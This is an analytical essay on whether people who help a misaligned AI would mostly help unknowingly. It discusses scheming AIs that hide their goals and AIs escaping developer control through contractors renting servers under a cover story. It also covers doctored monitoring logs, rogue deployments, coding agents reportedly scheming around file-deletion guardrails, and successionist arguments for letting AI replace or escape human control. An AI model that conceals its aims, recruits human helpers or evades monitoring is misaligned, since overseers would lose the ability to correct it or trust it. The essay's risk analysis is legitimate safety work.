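# Why most human help to a misaligned AI would likely be unknowing

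## What it means to help a misaligned AI without knowing it

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system tried to gain power or escape the control of the people who run it, it would probably need someone to do things for it, such as pay a bill, sign a lease, vouch for it to a regulator, or install a program. A helper is anyone whose actions advance the system's goals, whether or not they know it.

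People who think about this risk disagree about whether the helpers would know what they were helping. Some think most would not, because the AI would hide its goals and they would believe it was safe. Others think the helpers who mattered would be knowing allies, acting from ideology, affection, greed or fear. The disagreement matters in practice because many organisations protect themselves by vetting, which means checking a person's background, ties and loyalty before and during access to something sensitive, but even an entirely loyal person can be fooled.

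### Misalignment, scheming and the need for people

An AI can become misaligned without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes two ordinary ways this can happen. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but didn't make more of the answers right. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

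These are mild cases. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the most extreme case as a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. Studies have not shown that any deployed frontier model has such an objective, so most of the helpers in this debate are still hypothetical.

A scheming AI pretends to be aligned, and aims to score well in training, so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes this from lesser kinds of fakery, in which an AI pretends to be better aligned than it is, or works out how its training scores it and aims for a high score, with no plan beyond that. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that standard training would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable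 than humans. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers their tracks well. To an outsider, that trader looks as lawful as an honest one and more effective, and most people helping a schemer would likewise see it only from outside.

An AI might need human help because it runs on computers, and whoever controls them can switch it off. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs trying to avoid shutdown would want their own servers and property, and that the authorities would have trouble detecting anything amiss if these officially belonged to a human. Human recruits could rent the servers. Karnofsky does not treat recruits as strictly necessary, because nobody has to appear in person to rent server time and an AI could pose as a customer.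 Identity checks are an obstacle to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them among the steps that models could not reliably complete, but its examples are 2025 tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now far behind the best models.

Other needs for human help look more durable. Cambridge researcher Umang Bhatt argues in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) need people to observe physical things, to verify, and to bear legal liability. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported in February 2026 that RentAHuman, a site where agents already hire people for physical jobs, had more than 11,000 job ads. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. That order doesn't suggest the agent was misaligned,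 but a misaligned agent could place an order in the same way.

### Four things a helper may or may not know

The sentence "She helped a misaligned AI" doesn't specify whether she knew the AI was misaligned. The U.S. Supreme Court had to resolve the same kind of ambiguity in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Justice Alito explained it with the example of a salesman who induced a customer to buy a damaged used car. The salesman obviously knew he was selling a car, but that description leaves open whether he knew it was damaged.

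With an AI there are four facts to be ignorant of. Take a contractor who gets an email from a small trading firm. The firm wants forty servers in two data centres, rented in the name of the contractor's company, with a software package installed on each. In truth the client is a misaligned AI, and the servers will run copies of it where its developer cannot reach them. Karnofsky imagined much the same cover, with AI activity that looks like a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance. The contractor may or may not know:

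1. **That an AI is behind the request.** The emails carry a manager's name, and nothing in them gives the game away.
2. **What the task is for.** The contractor believes the servers will run trading software.
3. **That the AI's goals are misaligned.** Even a contractor who knows the client is an AI, and knows the servers will hold copies of it, may take this for an ordinary backup.
4. **That its success would hurt people.** A contractor could learn that the AI has goals its developer never chose and still expect no harm to come of them.

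A person can know one of these facts without knowing the next. RentAHuman exists so that AI clients can hire people, so a worker there can know that the client is an AI without knowing any of the other facts. Bhatt wants a rule that workers be told when an AI agent is directing them. That would be a real improvement, but it would not help them learn the other three facts.

The third fact separates knowing from unknowing help. An unknowing helper does not know that the AI's goals are misaligned. The common word "dupe" is slightly too narrow here, because it means someone who has been deceived, and the AI may not have lied. *Will misaligned AIs know that they’re misaligned?*, an essay on an online forum, describes systems that are "unknowingly misaligned", meaning that they are less able than their human overseers to predict how badly they will behave later. Such an AI could sincerely assure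 the contractor that it did not want to escape anyone's control, and the contractor would be just as mistaken in believing it as if it had lied.

### One rented server, several kinds of helper

The contractor who believes the trading firm is real is a clear example of an unknowing helper. Now suppose he notices that the client never takes a call, that the firm seems to have no staff, and that the software is far too big for the job. If he suspects the truth and could look inside the package but chooses not to, he is wilfully blind.

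US law defines that category more narrowly. Under the test in *Global-Tech*, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, the company in that case, had copied a rival's deep fryer. It chose a model sold abroad, knowing it would have no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough, but that mere indifference to a known risk would not have been. By that standard, a contractor who arranges for log files to be deleted before he can read them is not an unknowing helper, but one who feels vaguely uneasy and is too busy to look into it still is.

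Many people would fall in between, including some at AI companies. An engineer might accept Carlsmith's 25% estimate and help deploy such a model anyway. She doesn't know that the model is scheming, 25% is hardly a high probability, and she hasn't avoided finding out more. If the model turns out to be a schemer, she will have helped it unknowingly, but nobody would call her innocent, because she knew the risk.

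A paid or coerced accomplice knows that something is wrong and acts for reward or out of fear. For example, the client offers our contractor triple the rate to put a false name on the lease, or threatens to publish the contractor's private messages. But the contractor may be mistaken about what is wrong. If he is sure that he is working for a human fraudster, he is knowingly taking part in an imagined fraud while unknowingly helping a misaligned AI. Any count that classifies him as only a knowing or only an unknowing helper will be biased.

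Last, a committed ally knows that the AI's goals conflict with human control or welfare and helps because they endorse the AI or its goals. This contractor rents the servers because he wants the copies to escape. He might accept successionism, the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humans as the dominant form of life. He might also dispute the fourth fact and think that a world under the AI's control would be kinder than the present one. He would still be helping knowingly, because he knows the third fact and has drawn his own conclusion from it.

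### The supporter who is wrong about the AI

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from people who look like committed allies of a misaligned AI but are not. Such a person knows that she is dealing with an AI and says so publicly. She defends it against its critics and would rent servers for it if it asked, but she wrongly believes that it is honest and means people well. That mistake makes her an unknowing helper under the definition above, even though she openly supports the AI.

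People might plausibly help an AI out of concern for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people are forming stronger emotional attachments to AI systems and that some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, though how many is very uncertain. Someone who frees an AI because it seems to be suffering has taken its side, but may have no view about its long-term goals.

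The word "ally" can obscure people like her, because it is sometimes used for unknowing helpers too. The Cold Takes essay says that AIs could recruit "human allies" through manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises, so a person whom the AI has deceived counts as an ally. Later, the same essay refers to "(unwitting, or allied) humans", as if the two were alternatives. Readers who use the first sense will find allies throughout stories about AI takeover and may conclude that knowing helpers matter most, even though many of those allies would be unwitting, as she is.

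An observer would see the same opinions and the same invoices from an unknowing helper as from a committed ally. The difference is that her help rests on a false belief about the AI. Correcting that belief would remove her reason for helping but leave the ally's untouched. People do not always drop a cause when their reason for it is gone, so this test shows what kind of helper she is now but does not predict what she would do next.

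### The US definition of insider threat

US security policy has long counted unwitting harm as part of insider threat. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy* defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to a US government resource, whether information, equipment, networks or personnel. It defines insider threat as the threat that such a person will "use her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to the country's security. Contractors and subcontractors count as employees under the policy. The policy dates from 21 November 2012, according to the *Maturity Framework* (2018) from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), which helps agencies apply it. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) still relies on the policy's definition of insider threat.

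Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from a group that tests AI models for deception, interprets the wording to mean that insiders pose a threat even if they believe their act is righteous or harmless. That covers both sincere supporters and duped contractors. (The memo itself proposes treating the AI as an insider.) *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a training aid from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, says that the unwitting insider "can be just as harmful as the malicious one".

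The definition fits the problem less well in two ways. First, it covers only people with authorised access. A contractor inside an agency is an insider, but one who rents commercial servers for a stranger has no access to anything that the government or the AI's developer would think to guard. Second, *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, divides unintentional threats into negligence, such as letting someone follow you through a secure door, and accident, such as mistyping an email address or opening an infected attachment. The infected attachment is closest to the contractor's case, but he may fit neither category, because he may do a careful job for a client who has misled him.

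### Three ways to count "most help"

The claim that most help would be unknowing requires a way to measure help, and there are at least three: the number of people who help, the number of helpful acts, and causal weight. Causal weight is how much a helper's acts raise the AI's chance of success, compared with what the AI would do without them.

Counting people, counting acts and measuring weight can give very different results. Suppose an AI gets 100 contractors to rent servers, one job each, without knowing what the servers are for. It also has one committed ally, an administrator at the company that built it, who doctors the monitoring logs every day for 200 days. The unknowing helpers are 100 of the 101 people involved, but they perform only 100 of the 300 acts. Suppose also that the plan has a 40% chance of success with everyone in place. The AI can replace any contractor who refuses,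 which keeps the chance near 40%, so each contractor has almost no weight. It can't replace the administrator, and his refusal would lower the chance to 10%, which gives him a weight of 30 percentage points. In this case, most of the help is unknowing when measured by people but not when measured by acts, and the claim seems to fail badly when measured by weight.

This comparison is tentative because weights of this kind do not add up neatly. If all 100 contractors refused together, the plan might collapse, so as a group they could weigh as much as the administrator does. A person's weight also doesn't depend on whether they know they are helping the AI. If the administrator were a loyal employee who ran a script every morning because the AI had described it as routine log maintenance, all 30 of his points would count as unknowing help.

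Counting by people also makes the claim too easy to establish. If a helper is anyone whose acts advance the AI's goals, then every customer whose subscription pays for its computing power is a helper, and nearly all of them are unknowing. That makes the claim close to true by definition, and people who think knowing allies are important can accept it. The disagreement is mainly about whether most help is unknowing when weighted by its importance, and to a lesser degree when counted by acts.

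The most consequential help may come from company executives, rather than from the contractor or the saboteur. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers what happens when AI companies put AI agents in charge of their research and development. Misaligned agents could then influence training so that later models are misaligned too. Few single human acts could help a misaligned AI more than approving this arrangement, and the executives who approved it would not need to know anything about the agents' goals.

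## The case that most helpers would not know

The argument that most helpers would not know they were helping a misaligned AI has five premises. A scheming AI gains by hiding its goals. While it hides them, it behaves much as an aligned system would, so people learn little about its goals by watching it. Ordinary users and staff vastly outnumber the people who would knowingly take its side. Asking openly for allies is risky, because most people would refuse and some would report it. The AI rarely needs to ask, because a large project can be divided into tasks that each look harmless.

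### Why a scheming AI would hide its goals

Carlsmith compares an AI in training to a politician on the campaign trail or a candidate at a job interview, who has reason to misstate their motives because someone else decides whether they get the power or the job. Carlsmith borrows a toy example from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which developers train a robot to go to location A when its goal is to reach location B. If the robot heads for B during training, the training will change it until its goal is A. If it goes to A until training is over, it can go to B without limit afterwards. Very many goals would give an AI the same reason to behave well during training, which is a large part of why Carlsmith takes scheming seriously.

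Penalising misconduct doesn't clearly help. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2023) imagines a system that breaks a server and gets a low score for it. The system might learn not to do such things, or it might learn to make sure that no human notices and marks it down. Either lesson would prevent the low score, and Christiano thought it unclear which one training would teach.

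A misaligned model may not benefit from hiding its goals. Training keeps adjusting the model even while it behaves well, so those goals may not survive, and the model may never get the power it is waiting for. A schemer also has to put effort into plotting and looking for chances to escape, which Carlsmith thinks could make it perform worse than a model that simply does the task.

Estimates since then have mostly been similar. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, gave about 25% for the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives about 15%, down from about 25%, for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, though its estimate for vastly superhuman systems changed little. These are personal guesses about slightly different systems, and Carlsmith says his own number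 came from his gut. The misalignment in current systems may also be milder. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes it as increasingly like "fitness-seeking", meaning motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and considers fitness-seekers notably safer than classic schemers in many ways.

But all of this concerns whether training will produce schemers. It has much less bearing on what a misaligned AI that wanted to escape its developer would tell its helpers. The contractor who rents servers for a fictitious trading firm would probably refuse if he knew the truth, and that is reason enough for the AI not to tell him, whichever theory of how goals survive training is right.

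Small-scale concealment already happens. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents in public sources, describes coding agents that schemed to get around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important files as a result. They did this to achieve an immediate objective, which is very different from hiding a lasting goal from everyone for years.

### What a year of good behaviour tells a helper

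Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI system is misaligned and hiding it, and the system then behaves well for a year. An aligned system had a 98% chance of doing so, because it could still make a visible mistake, and a system hiding its misalignment had a 95% chance, because it could reveal itself by accident.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to follow with counts. Of 1,000 such systems, 900 are aligned and 100 are concealing. At the end of the year 882 of the aligned systems and 95 of the concealing ones have a clean record. That makes 977 clean systems, of which 95 are misaligned:

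(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.095 / 0.977 ≈ 9.7%

So a year of perfect conduct has lowered the company's estimate from 10% to 9.7%. Ten such years would lower it to about 7.5%, but only if each year counts as fresh evidence.

These inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that a concealing system has a 95% chance of a clean year. If a misaligned system did not try to conceal anything and had only a 50% chance of a clean year, the same clean record would lower the company's estimate to 5.4%. A slip would also be weaker evidence of misalignment than one might expect. With the original numbers, 18 aligned systems and 5 concealing ones slip during the year, so a company that sees a slip should estimate about a 22% chance of misalignment. An honest mistake is still the more likely explanation, so a helper who accepts it is reasoning well.

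More testing doesn't fully solve this. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers AI systems that can detect signs of a test and act on them. He proves that if two such systems have different goals but would produce the same results in every test the evaluator can run, no number of those results will show which system is being tested. In the example above, the 98% and 95% would be equal, and the company's estimate would stay at exactly 10%. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt made the test explicit. It complied less reliably when the prompt only implied a test. Tests still catch failures, but proof of alignment would require other evidence, such as evidence from the system's internal workings.

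*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) makes a related point with a simple game in which an AI can comply, defect or pretend. Pretending means doing whatever best serves the AI's own aims without any risk of detection, and the evaluator can't tell it from complying. A misaligned AI would never choose to comply, because pretending always serves its aims better. A helper is worse off than the Bayes example suggests, since some of what the helper takes for good conduct may already be serving the AI's aims.

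*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Researchers tried to infer the profiles of AI agents from their decisions, and identified the agents' motivations 98–100% of the time but their belief systems only 34% of the time, about twelve times better than chance. If motivations are that easy to infer, concealment may be harder than the argument assumes. But the researchers had controlled agents, known profiles to learn from and hundreds of thousands of decisions, while the contractor has a few dozen emails from a client who is trying to mislead him.

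Helpers who don't know at first would have a better chance of noticing something as the AI's plan advances. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post about predicting AI motives, compares a schemer with an AI that wants high scores for their own sake and with one that has a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. All three would behave the same way in training. Once in use, the schemer would start doing things the others have less reason to do, such as disabling oversight or influencing the alignment of later models. An aligned system may also want more money and computing power for good ends, but it would hold back where getting them caused conflict.

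### How many people would knowingly take its side

It is hard to estimate how many people would knowingly side with a misaligned AI, but suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand would. An AI with 100 million users would then have 100,000 potential allies and 99.9 million other users who might help it unknowingly. Most of its potential helpers would therefore be unknowing, but this doesn't show that most of its help would come from them, because 100,000 allies are far more than any plan is likely to need.

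A better version of the argument is about jobs rather than people. Some kinds of help can come only from whoever holds a certain job, and the AI usually has no say in who that is. If a team of 50 runs the monitoring system at an AI company, and one person in a thousand is a potential ally, the team has about a 5% chance of including at least one. If the AI needed something from ten such teams, it would most likely find no ally in any of them, and it would almost never find one in all ten. In the teams without an ally, it would have to rely on people who don't know what they are doing for it.

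This assumes that the staff of AI companies are like everyone else. People who like the idea of AI replacing humans might be unusually keen to work there. If one employee in 50 were a potential ally, the chance of finding at least one in a team of 50 would rise to 64%, and the argument from posts would be much weaker.

The AI may also need helpers in fewer positions than a human plotter would. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that AI agents in charge of research would be privileged insiders themselves. It quotes an assessment that agents inside AI companies already plausibly have the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without its developer's permission. An agent with such access mainly needs its human colleagues to keep approving its work, which they would do anyway.

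### The risk of asking openly

Suppose the AI does look for knowing allies, and that one person in twenty agrees to help while half of the others report the approach. On average, the AI would then be reported 9.5 times for each ally it gains. Its chance of gaining an ally before the first report would be a little under 10%.

Asking under a pretext is much safer for the AI. Someone who declines to rent servers for what they believe is a trading firm has learned nothing worth reporting.

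The calculation depends heavily on how well the AI chooses whom to ask. If a proportion *a* of the people it approaches agree, and a proportion *r* of the rest report it, there will be *r*(1 − *a*)/*a* reports for each ally it gains. If the AI approaches only people who have spent months telling it that they would help it escape, half of them might agree, and only one in ten of the others might report it. The number then falls to one report for every ten allies. An AI that talks privately with a great many people would be unusually well placed to find such people. It could also sound people out gradually, with remarks that it could later pass off as hypothetical.

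A report also has to persuade someone. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that leaks often leave people unsure what to believe. He notes that people have made what sounded like confessions about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King, yet the conspiracy theories have not become accepted fact. A user who reports that a chatbot asked for help escaping may well be told that it was role-play or a malfunction. But if the conversation took place on the developer's own system, the developer can read it, whereas few human conspirators leave a transcript of every attempt at recruitment. One report would be easy to dismiss, but 9.5 reports for each ally would probably start an investigation.

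### How many people can keep a secret

Once it has its allies, the AI also needs them to keep quiet. The physicist David Robert Grimes built a model of this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance *p* of giving it away in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If *N* people know, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

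L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, ran for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. In the Tuskegee experiment, US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. An FBI scandal over unsound forensic evidence took six years to emerge. PRISM and Tuskegee both gave a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year, while the FBI case gave about 245 in a million.

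Grimes wanted to show that huge conspiracies are implausible. Even at the lowest rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly have come out within four years. But for small groups, the same formula gives very low chances of a leak within five years:

| People who know | At Grimes's lowest leak rate | At his highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
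| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |

Hagen raises two serious objections to the model. First, all three secrets in the sample came out, so it leaves out undiscovered conspiracies, and a rate based on it may be too high. Second, Grimes counted whole workforces rather than the people who knew, which would make the rate too low. For PRISM, Grimes used the agency's entire staff of 30,000 but said the number who knew was probably much smaller. If only 300 people knew, the rate for that case would be about a hundred times higher.

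*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, by a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), identified an error in the equations for groups that shrink over time. Grimes fixed the error in a *Correction* (2016), and it doesn't affect groups of constant size like those in the table. Another reader in the same thread said that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three such different cases, and the journal's handling editor answered that three estimates were better than none. The editor's answer is fair, but the estimates have improved little since. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to claims about the pandemic and reused his lowest rate from 2016.

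None of these problems makes much difference for a very small circle. Even at a leak rate a hundred times Grimes's lowest, ten people would have only about a 2% chance of leaking a secret within five years. This suggests that knowing allies would not be too dangerous to have, and that the danger is mostly in finding them. If one person in twenty accepted, an AI that wanted ten allies would have to approach about 200 people. Ninety-five of them would report it, and another 95 would refuse and say nothing but would still know.

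Unknowing helpers, by contrast, don't count towards *N*, since Grimes includes only people with adequate knowledge of the deception. In his model, even ten thousand of them would not raise the chance of a leak. This understates the risk they pose to the secret. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, observes that none of the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets had been a conspirator. They worked nearby, found out and were appalled. An unknowing helper is in much the same position, close to the secret and with no stake in keeping it.

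### Dividing a plan into harmless tasks

Dentith also describes how a conspiracy can look big even if only a few people know its full extent. Staff at the National Security Agency could process data without knowing that the agency had obtained it illegally. FBI agents could rely on forensic evidence in court without knowing that senior colleagues doubted it. Dentith calls such people "unwitting conspirators". Spies have also long used people who did not know they were helping.

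The work of escaping a developer's control would be easy to divide among several people. One person rents servers, another installs a package on them, a clerk pays the invoices, and a network engineer permits a large transfer of data between two sites. People do each of these jobs every day for honest clients. If a task needs explaining, the AI could usually give a respectable reason. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of scheming in AI agents, warns its human raters that an agent may present a bid for power as "improving efficiency" or "enhancing security".

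In a human conspiracy, at least one person has to know the whole plan, and that person might defect or reveal it, even by accident. A misaligned AI could keep the plan to itself, so possibly no human would know it.

The division has limits, because some tasks look bad however one describes them, such as doctoring the logs that would reveal an intruder. An administrator might do it once if the AI said it was routine maintenance, but a colleague who checked the work would ask why. Grimes makes the same point against theories of scientific fraud, arguing that a few dishonest researchers could not fool a whole field because other scientists would examine their data. Hagen replies that reviewers often can't detect fudged numbers, especially when the results are what they expected. Whether an AI's helpers stay unaware therefore depends a lot on whether anyone competent looks at how their tasks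 fit together.

Christiano expects fewer people to be able to do this as time goes on. He describes a future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, even before anything has gone wrong. Very few humans understand the most important domains. He doesn't think this is bad in itself. He points out that most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that someone does. People in his future would have the same trust, but there might be no human who understood how these systems worked.

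### When the AI isn't hiding anything

The premises so far are mostly about deception, but an AI that doesn't know it is misaligned also has unknowing helpers. Suppose a city uses an AI system to choose which roads to repair, but training has taught the system to reduce complaints instead of accidents. It sends crews to the streets where residents complain most and sincerely reports that the programme is going well. The engineers who carry out its plans are advancing a goal that nobody chose or has noticed.

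Research on loss of control allows for such cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which they don't. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

These cases strengthen the claim about unknowing help because the road-repair system can't have a committed ally when no one knows there is anything to be committed to. But they add less than they seem to. Such a system isn't trying to gain power, so helping it may do harm without bringing a takeover any closer. It also doesn't try to hide the harm. Anyone who checks the accident figures will see the problem, so the system is closer to the one with a 50% chance of a clean year than to the one with a 95% chance.

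### Whether the argument is circular

An obvious objection is that this argument seems circular, since if an AI hides its goals, of course its helpers don't know them. Researchers even include concealment in the definition of scheming. Raters for *SchemeArena* may call an agent's conduct scheming only if the agent deliberately hides it, and *Scheming in the wild* defines scheming as covert misalignment.

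The objection is right about part of the argument. The definitions leave open whom the AI hides from and for how long. An AI could deceive its developer completely and still confide in one sympathetic engineer. The premises about recruitment and divided tasks suggest that confiding in someone would seldom be necessary and would usually be unwise, but these premises are empirical claims and could be false.

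It is harder to show that the AI's goals would stay hidden for as long as human help matters to it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends modelling a powerful misaligned AI as one that hides its misalignment until it is confident that it can overpower humans. If that is right, the goals would stay hidden long enough, because by then the AI would presumably have little need of human help. But the paper classes this assumption as a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is near enough to the truth to be useful. Nobody has observed a powerful misaligned AI behaving this way, and the support the paper cites is that current AIs have some awareness of their situation and that an intelligent agent won't reveal something when revealing it would hurt its chances.

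The secrecy wouldn't have to be perfect or permanent. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen cites, argues that exposing a conspiracy is different from defeating it, because many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. Suppose an AI needs 100 helpers for three years, and after two years they see credible evidence that it is misaligned. Ninety leave and ten stay, now knowing what they are helping. The helpers did 2,400 months of work before they saw the evidence and 120 months after, so about 95% of the help was unknowing.

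Counting months could be misleading, though. If the first two years were only preparation and the last year decides whether the plan succeeds, the ten who stayed may have most of the influence on the outcome. Knowing helpers could matter in a similar way if the AI overrated its strength and revealed itself too soon, if its developer detected its hidden goals (which researchers have tried to do in experiments), or if there were a long open struggle like those in some takeover stories. In each case the AI would still need help after people had learned what it was, and anyone who helped it then would do so knowingly.

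## The case that knowing allies would matter more

People can think knowing allies would matter more while accepting that unknowing helpers would outnumber them. On this view, a few people who understood what the AI wanted and chose to help could raise its chance of success more than thousands who thought they were doing something else. This is right only if an ally is much more useful than a dupe and the AI can find some allies.

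### What an ally can do that a dupe can't

Suppose the data centre's security staff ring the contractor and ask why his trading servers are sending out so much data at night. If he believes the cover story, he will probably try to help, perhaps by handing over the logs or agreeing to switch the machines off while they investigate. A contractor who knew the truth would see the danger and make up an excuse.

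A cover story guides a dupe only in situations the AI foresaw. Suppose a plan runs into 20 surprises like that phone call, and a single wrong reaction ruins it. A dupe who reacts in the AI's favour 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting through all 20 (0.9^20). An ally who does so 99% of the time has about an 82% chance. The gap shrinks if the dupe can ask his client what to do, and an AI client could answer within seconds. But he has to think to ask, and the security staff may want an answer while he is on the phone.

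A knowing ally also volunteers information. She can warn the AI that an audit is due on Thursday because she knows why it matters, while someone who is helping unknowingly has no reason to mention the audit, even if they also know the date.

Allies in positions of authority might have the largest effect. The head of security at an AI company decides which alerts to investigate, whom to hire and what to tell the board. An ally in that job could decide hundreds of such questions in the AI's favour and appoint people who would do the same. But an honest head of security who trusted the AI would decide most of them the same way. They would differ when good evidence against the AI turned up, which the ally would hide instead of acting on. Allies are also more likely than unknowing helpers to keep helping after the AI is exposed, when helpers in general see such evidence.

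Most of a knowing ally's extra value comes when something goes wrong. An AI might depend on allies in a long struggle, but it would gain little from them if its plan went smoothly.

### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Successionism has some eminent defenders. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems through reward), argued for it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that humanity has no unified view of how the world should be run, and no government that could impose one. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable.

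That conclusion doesn't give anyone a reason to help. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to steer the result. Sutton is enthusiastic because he also believes that designing intelligent beings is a transition on the scale of the formation of stars, planets and life, and that people should be proud of it. He thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him more open to change. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, quotes him in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*. Sutton asks his audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, then asks, "is it so bad?" In his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and to avoid centralised control based on fear or safety.

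Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events around the idea of a "worthy successor". According to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an AI so powerful and wise that people would be happy to let it, instead of humanity, decide how life develops from then on. He thinks consciousness, which humanity now carries, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He asks why people shouldn't let AI carry it much further, if AI could do so and have experiences better than any human could imagine.

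Some of the people who listen to Faggella have jobs that would matter to a misaligned AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he would accept human extinction. Attending doesn't imply agreement, though. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed.

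Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2008) that humanity would split between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines called artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He expected the conflict to end in a war that would kill billions. In his account, Cosmists argue that a human life lasts about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, and that human concerns look petty beside what an artilect could understand and do. He expected Cosmists to treat building artilects as a scientific religion, and expected human curiosity, commercial profit and military rivalry to drive the work too. He described himself as torn between the two sides, but in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he judged human extinction less tragic than a future in which artilects are never built.

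Others have reached similar conclusions without the cosmology. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be to develop intelligent machines and then bring about human extinction. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a forum essay, argues more narrowly that utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total wellbeing, have no inherent reason to prefer a future dominated by humans to one dominated by AIs if they count every sentient being equally. The essay still calls human extinction a terrible outcome, so it shows how someone could arrive at successionism from a respectable starting point without wanting anyone dead.

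### Why the idea might spread

Jan Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, offers an explanation of its appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is uncomfortable. Successionism removes the discomfort by letting them see themselves as heroes who are on the right side of history and whose work will turn out well. It draws on attitudes and ideas already in circulation, including disgust at human cruelty, opposition to speciesism, the picture of AIs as humanity's children and the belief that nobody can stop progress.

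If Kulveit is right, the pressure is strongest on people who work closest to advanced AI, and it will grow as the technology improves. Potential allies could then be far more common inside AI companies than outside them, which would matter a lot for the last section's argument about posts.

Kulveit offers a theory of why people might adopt successionism, but no measurements of how many have. He lists several other ways people relieve the same discomfort, such as thinking it is better if the good guys build the technology first, and he calls successionism a less common result. An engineer who tells herself she is one of the good guys wouldn't knowingly help a misaligned AI, although it might be able to trick her into helping.

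AI systems may also spread the idea themselves. Kulveit expects chatbot personas to survive when users copy them, and users tend to copy the ones that claim to be conscious, form bonds or seem to need protection. Companies push against this by training their assistants to appear harmless and often to deny being conscious. Kulveit thinks the net effect is unclear, but that talk of partnership and AI rights will probably spread more easily than open calls to replace people.

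### People who think AI systems are wronged

Someone can want to free an AI without wanting it to rule. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people might regard some of them more as citizens than as tools. On that view, a developer's controls on an AI could themselves be wrong, and an employee who helped the AI get around them would feel like a rescuer.

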